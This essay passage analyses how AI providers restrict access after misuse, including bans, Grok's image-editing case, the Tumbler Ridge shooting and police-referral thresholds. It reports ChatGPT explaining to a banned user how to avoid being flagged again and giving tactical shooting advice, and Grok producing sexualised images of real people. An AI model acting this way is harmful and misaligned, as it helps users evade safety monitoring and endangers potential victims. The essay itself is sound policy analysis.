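*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the options into five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use a model, restrictions on its features, bans on particular applications, and shutdown. The paper focuses on catastrophes, such as a user designing a new pathogen, but most of the measures also work against fraud or spam. Companies have since added milder steps, such as warnings and temporary pauses, and have had to deal with stolen keys and large networks of accounts.

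| Measure | What it stops | How fast it works | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing one answer | The harm that answer would do | While the model is writing | People with an honest reason to ask |
| Warning the user | Impulsive or careless misuse | At once, if the user listens | Almost nobody |
| Slowing the account | Bulk work, such as spam or distillation | From the next request | Heavy users, if the limit covers everyone |
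| Suspending the account | All use of it for a time | From the next request | Anyone who shares the account |
| Banning the account | All use of it for good | From the next request | Anyone who shares the account |
| Banning linked accounts | The part of a network that investigators have found | After the linking, which can take days | People linked by mistake |
| Revoking a key | Anyone using that key | From the next request | The owner, whose software stops working |
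| Cutting off a business customer | All use through its product | From the next request, after any notice period | All of the business's own customers |
| Closing a region | People who connect from there openly | Within hours | Every honest user in the region |
| Withdrawing a feature | One kind of misuse, whoever is behind it | Hours or days | Everyone who used the feature properly |
| Withdrawing a model | All misuse of the hosted model | 16 hours and three days in two early cases | Every user, and every product built on the model |

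These speeds leave out the time a provider needs to make up its mind, which is often the longest part.

OpenAI has recently been adding measures milder than a ban. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone appears to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* also announced interventions that interrupt harmful behaviour and point people towards help. These steps probably suit someone who is angry or ill better than a professional criminal, who can use a warning to learn what to avoid. Once OpenAI has established a bannable offence, it aims to revoke access immediately and may also ban the user's other accounts.

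Slowing an account works only against people who need volume. At the peak of the Alibaba-linked distillation campaign, the average account sent about 850 requests a day, so a daily cap of 100 per account would have cut the traffic by almost 90% until the operators opened more accounts. A cap would not have affected the low-volume campaign against OpenAI.

Closing a region has a similar weakness, because it stops only people who don't hide where they are, and the platform behind the chikungunya grant application hid its location. OpenAI blocked Italy in 2023 because of a dispute over privacy law, not in response to misuse.

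For the broadest measures, O'Brien and colleagues recommend an allowlist of customers, such as emergency services, who keep their access when the provider restricts the general public. They also want providers to agree in advance with critical customers on fallbacks, such as an older model, other software or human staff. Without such plans, a provider may hesitate to withdraw a dangerous model because of the damage that would do.

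Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it produced made-up information. These early withdrawals were relatively easy because neither system had been available long enough for many businesses to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models built into thousands of other products, especially if competitors keep theirs running.

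Who is allowed to restrict access also matters. O'Brien and colleagues suggest automatic restrictions where a person would be too slow, with a low threshold for gentle measures and a high one for drastic measures. For other cases, they cite Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on the production line stop the line. In one of their invented scenarios, a model starts misbehaving at night and the head of the security team shuts it down while the chief executive is asleep. OpenAI now has a written plan for safety incidents and response teams to contain them, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

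Cutting off access contains a problem but doesn't fix its cause. If a user has been designing a pathogen, closing the account stops that user, but the model may still help the next person who asks. If the user has already shared the design, the ban comes too late to contain it, but repairing the model is still worthwhile.

### Ban at once or watch first

In ordinary cybersecurity, defenders sometimes leave an intruder alone for a while. O'Brien and colleagues explain in a footnote that an attacker who doesn't know they've been discovered may reveal who they are, what they want and how to keep them out. Banning a user early gives up the chance to learn this.

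The comparison with cybersecurity is limited, because a company that watches an intruder in its own network mostly risks its own data, while an AI provider that watches an attacker risks other people's. The provider's model also keeps doing part of the attacker's work in the meantime.

A rough calculation shows when watching could still be worth it. Suppose that every account in a network does the same harm each day, and that investigators don't yet know about a share u of the accounts. If the provider bans the known accounts now, the hidden ones carry on for another T days. If it watches for w days instead, it finds them all and bans them together. Watching then does less harm only if:

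w < u × T

In a hypothetical network of ten accounts, investigators know four, and the hidden six would survive for 30 days after an early ban. Watching before banning would reduce misuse if it took less than 18 days. A ten-day watch would allow 100 account-days of misuse (ten accounts for ten days), compared with 180 after an early ban. But if investigators already knew nine of the ten, watching would reduce misuse only if it took less than three days. A ten-day watch would still allow 100 account-days, compared with 30 from the one hidden account after an early ban.

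A third option is to ban each account on discovery and keep looking. If investigators found the six hidden accounts at an even pace over the same ten days, the accounts would run for an average of about five days, or 30 account-days in total. That is better than both of the other choices, provided the bans don't keep investigators from finding the remaining accounts.

A provider that keeps logs can often close an account and go on studying it. Anthropic did this with the Chinese espionage campaign in 2025 and still mapped the campaign in ten days, although outsiders can't tell whether it missed some accounts. A ban can even help the search, as it did when one distillation campaign's traffic moved to a second pool of accounts. The case for leaving an account open to watch it is stronger when the provider has no stored text, because live traffic may then be the only evidence it can get.

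The calculation also ignores that some harms are worse than others. The provider first needs to establish whether someone is being hurt now and whether the damage can be undone. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates could take over a company's cloud systems in hours, so watching attackers that fast for even one day is hard to defend. A distillation campaign takes some of the model's answers and perhaps some of the provider's commercial advantage, so watching it for a few days is acceptable. The provider can probably also wait before cutting off an influence operation whose posts hardly anyone reads.

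The provider should also consider how much the offender depends on the model. If the model is running the attack, a ban may stop it within seconds. If someone is planning a shooting, a ban removes a source of advice, but the person can still carry out the shooting, and the provider can no longer see what they are planning. These are reasons to consider telling the police, but they don't justify continuing to answer questions about the plan.

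Sometimes the provider can leave the account open and block only the dangerous answers. This gives investigators time without giving the offender much help, and a refusal is a less obvious warning than a ban because innocent users get refusals too. But it relies on the classifier catching nearly all of these answers, and it works badly when the offender splits a job into harmless-looking pieces. I'm inclined to think no provider should start monitoring an account without setting an end date.

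### When closing the account is not enough

A provider may close an account while an agent using it is hours into a job. The agent's software usually runs on the user's computer and sends a request to the model before each step, so the provider can stop the agent by refusing the next request.

OpenAI does this with its own research jobs. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the delay comes from a cache that stores permissions for a short time, and OpenAI is trying to shorten it. In those 35 seconds, an agent making three requests a second, about the pace of the espionage campaign at its busiest, could make another 105 requests. If Control Room itself breaks down, every job it covers stops. That is sensible in a laboratory, but on a public service the same rule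 would cut off every innocent customer whenever the system failed.

Cutting off an account doesn't undo what its agent has already done. Malware installed on a victim's computer will keep running, so the victim still needs a warning. The cutoff may also stop an honest company's agent halfway through moving a database. The provider should accept that risk when an attack is in progress, but if its suspicion is weaker, it would do better to let the current job finish and refuse to start another.

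When a key is stolen, the provider should revoke it and leave the account open. The owner's software will stop working until the owner installs a new key, which is a nuisance but much better than a ban. Before issuing a replacement, the provider has to check that the thief doesn't control the whole account, or the thief may get the new key too. Revoking one key may also do little to stop someone like the French-speaking hacktivist, whose software rotated among several keys.

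Trusted customers' accounts are especially attractive to attackers. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a company under attack considers keeping its model open to customers on its allowlist, but shuts everyone out because the attackers could break into those accounts. The same worry applies to the security professionals Anthropic has verified, because the looser safeguards on their accounts would make their credentials more useful to an attacker.

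O'Brien and colleagues say that identifying an offender who is a business's own customer may require the business to check identities and agree to share data. In most cases the provider should send the business enough detail to find the offender, and block that kind of request on the business's key until the offender is found. If the business refuses, or if, like the chikungunya platform, it exists mainly to get around the rules, the provider can cut off its access entirely.

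Cutting off access is much easier if the contract allows it. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that providers write the right to restrict access into their terms from the start, and make exceptions to any guarantee that the service will stay available. Otherwise a provider could owe customers money for every hour a dangerous model stays switched off, which would give it a reason to bring the model back too soon.

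O'Brien and colleagues call the restrictions "largely unenforceable" for downloaded weights, so their framework leaves out open models. The publisher can stop offering the model for download, which will deter some people who don't yet have it, but existing copies keep working. Downloadable models also make bans from hosted models less effective, because a banned user can switch to a downloadable one. Some operators already use several models, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026).

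### Grok's image editing

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked xAI's chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, and it often did. Users made and spread at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images this way, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

X first targeted individual users. In early January its Safety account threatened consequences for anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content, as Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported. But there were far too many offenders to handle one by one. Citing internal documents, Vergnolle writes that Grok's safety team supposedly had two or three people for most of 2025, while an outside estimate put Grok's users at 83.5 million a month by the end of the year. Three people spending one minute on each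 of the 23,000 images would have needed 16 working days, without reviewing the pictures of adults or the new images that kept arriving. X's own moderators could have helped, but banning a user doesn't remove a picture that has already spread.

But all these users relied on the same tool, so one change to it could stop people nobody had identified. X first limited the tool to paying subscribers, which drew accusations of "monetizing abuse", according to *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools* by the law firm Crowell. Then, late on January 14, xAI restricted image editing for all users. X said it had taken technical measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Crowell notes that the ban applied only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

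By then Ofcom, the British media regulator, had been involved for nine days. It contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation on January 12, according to its *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026). xAI could have switched off image editing for everyone on the first day and worked out a narrower restriction afterwards. People editing harmless photographs would have lost the feature for a week or so, which seems minor given what other users were doing with it.

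Ofcom called the restriction "a welcome development" but kept its investigation open, according to Reuters' *UK presses on with Grok deepfake probe despite Musk’s climbdown* (2026). Musk had dismissed the British moves as "any excuse for censorship". The fine could be up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, but Ofcom's *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act*, a reply to a freedom of information request made in January, confirmed that the regulator had issued no contravention notices to X or xAI. The European Commission also opened an investigation, and Vergnolle was still waiting for the outcome on December 3, in the week that an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

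There is little evidence on whether the restriction worked, and it is not encouraging. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit AI-generated images still on the Grok platform. This shows that xAI failed to clean up the platform, but it is weaker evidence that the editing restriction failed, because some of the images may have dated from before January or come from a part of Grok that the restriction didn't cover. To settle the question, xAI would have to publish how many of the restricted requests Grok received and fulfilled each day before and after January 14.

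## Deciding whether to warn the police

Someone planning a shooting can still carry it out after being banned, so the provider also has to decide whether to warn the police. American and Canadian laws mostly leave that decision to the provider.

In June 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to warn the police about a ChatGPT user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. It banned her without telling them, and eight months later she killed eight people.

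### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, and human reviewers considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning". Mother Jones (2026) reported that staff had debated telling the police before the company's leaders decided against it.

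Survivors and victims' families suing OpenAI allege that its investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). In thirty complaints filed on September 2, 2026, plaintiffs also allege that the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators. The plaintiff in one complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", which means that they believe it but may lack direct proof. In *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, Bond (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the decision and said the investigators report to Kwon himself. The quoted statement does not address whether the investigators recommended telling the RCMP.

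Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning users failed to link to the first. On February 10, 2026, she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. About 25 other people were hurt, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI began contacting the RCMP two days later. It found the second account only after her name became public, and reported that account to the RCMP too.

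After The Wall Street Journal revealed the ban, Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa. In a letter on February 26, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account under its revised rules "if it were discovered today". AP reported that David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called this "cold comfort" for the families.

O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had started working with outside experts on its referral criteria "several months ago", but she did not say when the new criteria took effect. If they took effect before February 10, OpenAI could have reviewed the accounts it had recently banned for violence and found this one, since it evidently still had enough of the record to judge the case in February. Any provider that loosens its referral criteria should review its recent bans under the new ones, since those bans are few compared with its live traffic.

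In a letter dated April 23, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police to the banned account. A local newspaper, Tumbler RidgeLines, published the letter, and OpenAI confirmed to Fortune (2026) that it was authentic. Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). Within a week, the families of seven victims had sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco.

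British Columbia filed its own suit there on September 21. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), the province wants damages for the cost of recovery and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. It also alleges that OpenAI deactivated the first account but did not permanently ban the user. The families make a similar claim, citing an OpenAI help page that told people with deactivated accounts how to register again. OpenAI responded to the province's suit that it remained committed to working with governments and law enforcement.

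Three days later, Mother Jones published the first detailed account of the chats. Its reporter, Mark Follman, told Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, that he had reviewed "significant portions" of them. According to Follman, OpenAI closed Van Rootselaar's first account over mass-killing scenarios set in a famous real shopping mall. She then used her second account to tell ChatGPT about the ban. The chatbot explained what had caused the flag and suggested ways to avoid another one. It sometimes refused her requests, but it also gave tactical advice about shooting people indoors. Her last exchanges, on the day of the attack, were about the times when school shootings happen.

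This account remains unconfirmed. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) noted that the magazine article does not disclose its sources and that OpenAI had not responded to questions about it. The magazine's parent organisation is also suing OpenAI over copyright. But the article quotes ChatGPT directly, and OpenAI could check those quotations against its logs. OpenAI's silence is weak evidence for or against the account, because companies facing lawsuits often say little.

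OpenAI has not told Follman whether its systems ever flagged the second account. If they did, someone may have decided for a second time not to call the police. Otherwise, the monitoring missed a user who had told the chatbot that she had already lost an account over violent content.

Nobody can know whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. The police already knew that Van Rootselaar was in trouble. They had gone to her home in 2023 after she started a fire, and had once taken guns from the house. Those guns were later returned to the family, but she used different ones in the attack. She had also spent time in hospital involuntarily. A referral might have persuaded officers who knew this history to visit again, or it might have changed nothing.

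### What counts as credible and imminent

OpenAI's old test was whether a threat was credible and imminent. A threat is credible if the person seems to mean it and could carry it out, and imminent if it could happen soon. In practice, reviewers looked for planning, and the clearest evidence of that is a target, a weapon and a date. The June account reportedly involved guns and a real mall, but nothing published so far suggests a date.

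Few people tell a chatbot the target, means and timing of planned violence. O'Leary said that OpenAI had therefore made its criteria "more flexible", so that a user can count as an imminent risk without discussing all three. For example, a user might spend weeks asking about past school shooters, upload violent pictures and mention a rifle in the house, but never name a school or a day. Under the old criteria reviewers would probably only have banned this user, but now they could also call the police.

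The wording of the test has hardly changed. *OpenAI had banned account of Tumbler Ridge, B.C., shooter* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports that OpenAI told CBC News on February 20 that the threshold was an "imminent and credible risk" of serious physical harm. OpenAI's policy of April 28 uses the same phrase. Reviewers now accept different evidence, but outsiders can't see what they accept.

In April, OpenAI also described how a case reaches the police. After an automatic flag, a trained reviewer reads the surrounding conversation and looks at the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the case, act on a breach of the rules, or escalate it. Staff investigate a small share of cases more deeply, using structured criteria to assess the risk and consulting mental health and behavioural experts on difficult ones. If they find an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police.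 The company has not published the criteria or said how long each stage takes.

Speed matters because some attackers leave very little time to respond. Before the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, the accused gunman asked ChatGPT how to take the safety off a shotgun. Mother Jones, citing a local television station's analysis of the chat logs, reported that the first shot to hit someone came less than three minutes after the answer. No human reviewer could have acted that fast. But he had earlier discussed suicide, asked what happens to school shooters in court, and asked when the student union was busiest. A teenager in Finland who stabbed three girls at his school had used ChatGPT for almost four months to prepare.

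In both cases, the time to refer the case to the police came before the attack was clearly imminent. A reviewer who waits to be certain about the timing may leave the police too little time to arrive.

### How often providers call the police

According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, OpenAI used to alert the authorities about users only 15 to 30 times in a typical year. Its staff wanted to do so more often, while its legal team argued for protecting users' privacy.

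OpenAI made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace it would make at least 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times the old number. Growth in ChatGPT's audience can explain only a small part of the increase. Yet 200 referrals is only about one for every six million weekly users.

OpenAI said these referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave almost no detail. It did not say which countries' police received them, how many concerned a specific victim or how many led to an arrest. Without data on outcomes, nobody outside the company can estimate the referrals' precision. OpenAI has promised a community safety report every six months, with the first due in early 2027 and covering the second half of 2026, but it has not committed to including any of these figures.

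As evidence, OpenAI linked to news reports of a cyberstalking case in Florida and the arrest of a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. Investigators allege that for two months the farmer told ChatGPT about his plans to murder his son, who was eight, and to attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. After 54 days in custody, the man was released on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His detention therefore began around June 20, so OpenAI probably made the referral in the second quarter, which would exclude it from the 200.

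The warning may well have saved a child's life. But the farmer denies guilt through his lawyer, who also objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. That objection deserves an answer whether or not the farmer is guilty, because without the replies, investigators can't tell whether "Tell me how he does it" continued a story that ChatGPT had been writing or a plan that he had brought to it.

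Drawing on press reports, *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic reported two users to the police within six weeks. In August, a man told Claude he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. He later said he had been joking, and by early September he faced no charges. Six weeks after his messages, a woman in Florida told Claude she would shoot up the county sheriff's office, and the next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's monitoring flagged the messages and staff reported them. Deputies arrested her, and she faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude as a diary.

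Both users named a target and claimed to have a gun, so they would have nearly met even OpenAI's old test. In the San Francisco case, the man wrote on a Friday afternoon, but Anthropic did not contact the police until 9 a.m. the following Tuesday, more than three and a half days later. Brinsa does not say when a reviewer first saw the messages. A company that treats a threat as imminent needs somebody on duty at weekends who can decide whether to contact the police.

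Brinsa mainly complains that Anthropic has published no threshold for these decisions. The August case makes this omission more awkward because the possible victims were Anthropic's own staff. Any company would report a threat to its chief executive, but without a published rule, nobody can tell whether a threat to a stranger would be reported too.

A low threshold for warning the police doesn't help if the provider doesn't read the conversations. Many companies buy business accounts because the provider promises to look at them only in exceptional circumstances. One threat assessment specialist told Mother Jones that most of the half-dozen recent chatbot cases he had seen involved possible violence at corporate workplaces.

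### Questions about poisons and biological weapons

Imminence is an even worse test for weapons that take months to make. In July 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons since the previous summer, and that some had received step-by-step instructions. OpenAI suspended the accounts but reported none of the users to the authorities, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*.

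No American law required a report. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) notes that experts thought some of the answers could be used in an attack. It adds that people have reportedly made similar attempts with other companies' chatbots, though it is unclear whether they meant harm or were testing the systems. A bill introduced in Congress in June would require developers to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents to the authorities, which is different from reporting a suspicious user.

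OpenAI had reasons to hesitate before warning the police. There is no named victim in a question about a toxin, and the person asking may be a crime writer or a researcher testing the safeguards. Reporting every such question would also discourage people from asking about poisons when a child has swallowed something.

But a ban alone was a poor response to the worst of these cases. If a user has already received workable instructions, closing the account doesn't take them back, and the user may be the only person outside the company who knows about them. Specialists could have examined each case, since there were only a few hundred over a year. They could have dismissed users who were only curious and referred to the police anyone who combined a detailed request with signs of intent, such as a grudge or an attempt to buy ingredients. For slow, catastrophic weapons, reviewers would do better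 to consider how much harm could follow and how seriously the user is pursuing the weapon than how soon the harm could occur.

In the chikungunya grant case, Anthropic shared its findings with government authorities, although it did not claim that the scientists intended harm.

### Child sexual abuse material

American providers have no such discretion over child sexual abuse material. Federal law requires them to report apparent cases to NCMEC, the national clearing house, once they know of them, but does not require them to search for cases. OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a quarter, some 300 times the number of its quarterly referrals to the police over violence. According to OpenAI, the reports covered 126,226 pieces of content, about one per report.

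Part of the gap comes from how much abuse material people upload, but reviewers also have to assess the two kinds of report differently. An illegal image is itself evidence of an offence, and software can often match it to a known file. With a violent conversation, which is usually lawful, the reviewer has to predict what its author will do next.

NCMEC also gives companies a single place to send their reports, and its staff sort them and pass them to the right police force. Nothing comparable exists for threats of violence. In the Brazilian case, the information went through the FBI and a foreign ministry. In the letter, O'Leary promised Canada a direct point of contact, which OpenAI apparently lacked before the shooting. Building a clearing house for threats might do more good than arguing over the wording of the threshold, because its staff could compare reports from several providers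 before sending officers to anyone's home.

### The argument for a lower threshold

People who want more referrals start from the difference in costs. A needless police visit is unpleasant, but a missed attacker may kill several people. Let p be the probability that a user will attack if nobody steps in, s the probability that a referral would prevent the attack, L the harm of the attack, and c the harm of a needless referral. A referral then does more good than harm when:

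p × s × L > (1 − p) × c

Suppose that an attack is 10,000 times as bad as a needless police visit, and that a referral would prevent one attack in five. The provider should then refer anyone whose chance of attacking is above about 1 in 2,000, which is far below the chance at which most people would call a threat credible.

The same numbers also show why others object. If every referral only just met that threshold, the police would visit 2,000 people for each real attacker, and 10,000 for each attack they prevented. They might also stop taking the referrals seriously. If the extra work cut the chance of preventing an attack from 1 in 5 to 1 in 50, the break-even probability would rise to about 1 in 200. The right threshold therefore depends partly on what the police can do with a report, which the provider doesn't control.

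A second argument is that the provider has only some of the relevant information. Threat assessment teams, which combine mental health and police expertise, try to gather what relatives, teachers and officers each know about a person. In Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI knew about the chats, and the police knew about the fire and the guns. If a provider waits until its own information is conclusive, it defeats the purpose of combining it with what others know. Classmates may see and report a threatening post on social media, but often only the provider can see a private chat.

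Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, told Mother Jones that monitoring of this kind "produces lots of false alarms" and that the police have often failed to act properly on reports they received. This is a strong objection to sending thousands of weak reports, but a much weaker one to sending the few dozen that a company's trained investigators are already arguing about.

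Critics also don't trust companies to make this decision alone. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that those looking at safety systems are the "same people who make money from it". Giansante points out in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* that banks must report suspected money laundering and health professionals also have reporting duties, whereas AI companies set their own threshold and face no penalty for setting it badly. Owen and Hayes argue in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that Canada should bring consumer chatbots under a revised online harms law.

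A warning to the police can have more immediate consequences than a bank's report. The bank's report goes to a government office for analysis, and the customer normally never hears about it, whereas a report that someone may be about to shoot people can bring armed officers to the house the same night. A legal duty with penalties only for failing to report would also push companies to report almost everyone, so any such law would need to protect a company that decides in good faith not to report.

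### Therapists and the duty to warn

The lawyers for Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom the Tumbler Ridge shooter severely wounded, rely on a comparison with *Tarasoff*, a case the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. A patient had told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. The court held that a therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. American states have since adopted different versions of the rule, some requiring a warning and others only permitting one.

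Because a chatbot company is not a therapist, the victims' lawyers have to show that it had a similar relationship with users. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) reports their argument that ChatGPT in effect practised psychology without a licence, which gave OpenAI a "special relationship" with some users and therefore a duty to act once it knew of a credible threat. The lawyers cite Altman's remark that young people use ChatGPT as a therapist.

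The comparison with therapists is strongest on knowledge. OpenAI's staff had read the conversations and thought them serious enough for a ban, so the company can hardly claim it was unaware of them. The comparison is weaker on expertise, because a therapist has usually met the patient, can ask further questions and may be able to arrange hospital care, while a reviewer has only the text and perhaps an email address.

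It is also unclear whom OpenAI should have warned. The *Tarasoff* duty protects an intended victim, but the first account reportedly concerned a mall, not the school, so warning the mall would not have helped anyone in Tumbler Ridge. The better argument for a referral was that the police might have investigated the user, whatever target she had mentioned. Even telling the police may not be enough, since the psychologist in *Tarasoff* did tell them.

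### The argument against more referrals

OpenAI defended its old threshold by saying that "over-enforcement" could distress young people and their families and raise privacy concerns. That is a serious point, although it sounded callous in February given how many people had been killed. Many of the people who describe violence to a chatbot are ill, frightened or very young, and armed officers who arrive expecting a gunman can make such a person's crisis worse, sometimes fatally.

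Supporters of a lower threshold can answer that there are alternatives to calling the police. OpenAI already notifies some parents, through linked accounts, when it sees possible signs of acute distress in a teenager, and in April it said that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact. A crisis team may also be better suited to respond than police officers. But a relative could be the intended victim, as in the Brazilian case, and many remote towns have only the police to send. When a provider does call the police, it should report any signs of illness as well as the threat.

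Warning the police may also discourage people from confiding in chatbots. Someone with violent thoughts they would never act on may find it easier to describe them to a machine than to a doctor, and news of an arrest over a "diary" could frighten that person into silence. OpenAI accepted a version of this argument for suicide when it said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The experience of therapists is partly reassuring, since they have worked under a duty to warn for half a century and still have patients. But a therapist can explain the limits of confidentiality at the first appointment, while few people read a chatbot's policies. A provider could at least explain the rule in the chat itself when a conversation turns to hurting others.

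A source in Canadian law enforcement told Mother Jones that OpenAI's ban looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk by letting the user move to another chatbot. Whatever the motive, reviewers who close an account for planned violence without calling the police should have to record why they didn't call.

The broadest objection is surveillance. Companies now scan private conversations on a scale that few police forces could match, and when they make a referral, they give the results to the state without a court order. ChatGPT also has users in countries where the police are a danger and where a furious message about an official could count as a threat. The scanning is mass surveillance even if, as supporters reply, 200 referrals a quarter is not. A provider can limit the damage by referring only cases of serious physical violence and by refusing to send referrals to governments that would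 abuse them.

It also has to decide how much of the conversation to send. Sending only the threatening messages protects privacy but can be unfair to the accused, as the Brazilian lawyer's complaint shows. The best compromise is probably to send every exchange that bears on the threat, including the model's replies and anything that suggests the user was joking or writing fiction, and to preserve the rest in case a court asks for it.

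## Keeping banned users from returning

A ban closes an account, but the person who used it may still want to do whatever broke the rules. They can return by opening a new account under different details, buying access from a reseller or proxy service, or using a stolen password or API key.

Some banned users move to another company's AI system. OpenAI disrupted an influence operation called "A2Z" in 2024. In its October 2025 threat report, OpenAI linked the people behind A2Z to an operation that Anthropic had exposed earlier that year. OpenAI could make the connection only because Anthropic had published enough detail.

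### The return of Stop News

The same report describes an operation that returned to ChatGPT itself. In October 2024, OpenAI wrote about "Stop News", a Russian influence operation, apparently run by a marketing company, whose websites posed as news outlets in Africa and Britain. A year later, OpenAI reported that it had banned a new set of accounts doing the same work.

OpenAI doesn't say what first drew its attention to the new accounts, but the operators' behaviour was recognisable. They posted ChatGPT's output on websites posing as the same outlets as before, and again combined this with writing advertisements for Russian businesses, including unlicensed gambling. Replacing an email address takes minutes, but an operator who gives up an established news brand has to build a new one.

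The operators made far fewer images than before, and the French agency VIGINUM noted that the operation's use of AI images had "fallen drastically" after Meta and OpenAI published their reports. The operators now had ChatGPT turn long Russian texts into scripts for short news videos and translate them into French. They sometimes had it write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video tools.

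The operators returned with new accounts after the first ban. OpenAI doesn't say when they opened these accounts, but by January 2025, three months after the first report, the operation's TikTok channel was showing an AI-generated newsreader praising Russia. The newsreader doesn't seem to have been made with OpenAI's models, so the operators may have continued with other tools before they returned.

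The operation's audience was small. Its main X account had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of the account's posts had more than four retweets. The most viewed video reached 63,300 views. These figures aren't good evidence that the ban weakened the operation, because OpenAI now thinks it overestimated the operation's reach in 2024. It had counted apparent partnerships with British websites, but later research found that those partnerships were probably fictional.

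### Matching a new account to an old one

The easiest countermeasure is to compare a new account's payment card, phone number, device and network address with those of banned accounts. Outside reports can supply more identifiers to check. For example, OpenAI found a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly sent phishing messages.

But innocent people can match a banned user too, because members of the same family, school or office share many of these details. An office may have hundreds of identical computers with the same settings, so two employees can match on both device and network. Phone companies also reassign old numbers, and people sell used phones.

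The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a provider checks three details at signup. An innocent person has a 1% chance of matching a banned account on each detail. A careless banned user has a 30% chance of leaving each detail unchanged, and a careful one has a 5% chance. If the details are independent, and a million innocent people sign up along with 1,000 careless and 1,000 careful banned users, the results are as follows.

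| Rule for blocking an account | Careless users caught | Careful users caught | Innocent people blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one detail matches | 657 | 143 | 29,701 |
| At least two match | 216 | 7 | 298 |
| All three match | 27 | 0 | 1 |

The broadest rule blocks nearly 30,000 innocent people and still misses 86% of the careful offenders. To catch most of the careful offenders, the provider would have to match on even weaker details, which more innocent people share. The figures in the last column are also too optimistic, because people who share one detail often share others. A banned user's sister may use the same card, laptop and network address, so even the narrowest rule would block her.

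Comparing behaviour, as investigators do when they link accounts within a network, works better than matching account details when a banned user has changed all of them. But it can also produce false matches. For example, a journalist who pastes Stop News articles into ChatGPT to analyse them could be mistaken for one of the operators, because both work with the same text.

Neither kind of matching is reliable. OpenAI already had a system for detecting repeat offenders when it missed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account. O'Leary promised afterwards to strengthen the system and prioritize finding the most dangerous offenders. This priority is sensible because a provider's staff can check weak matches to a few hundred violent users, but not to everyone it has ever banned for spam. For most other bans, the provider should follow up a match with a closer look or an identity check before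 blocking anyone.

### Identity and organisation checks

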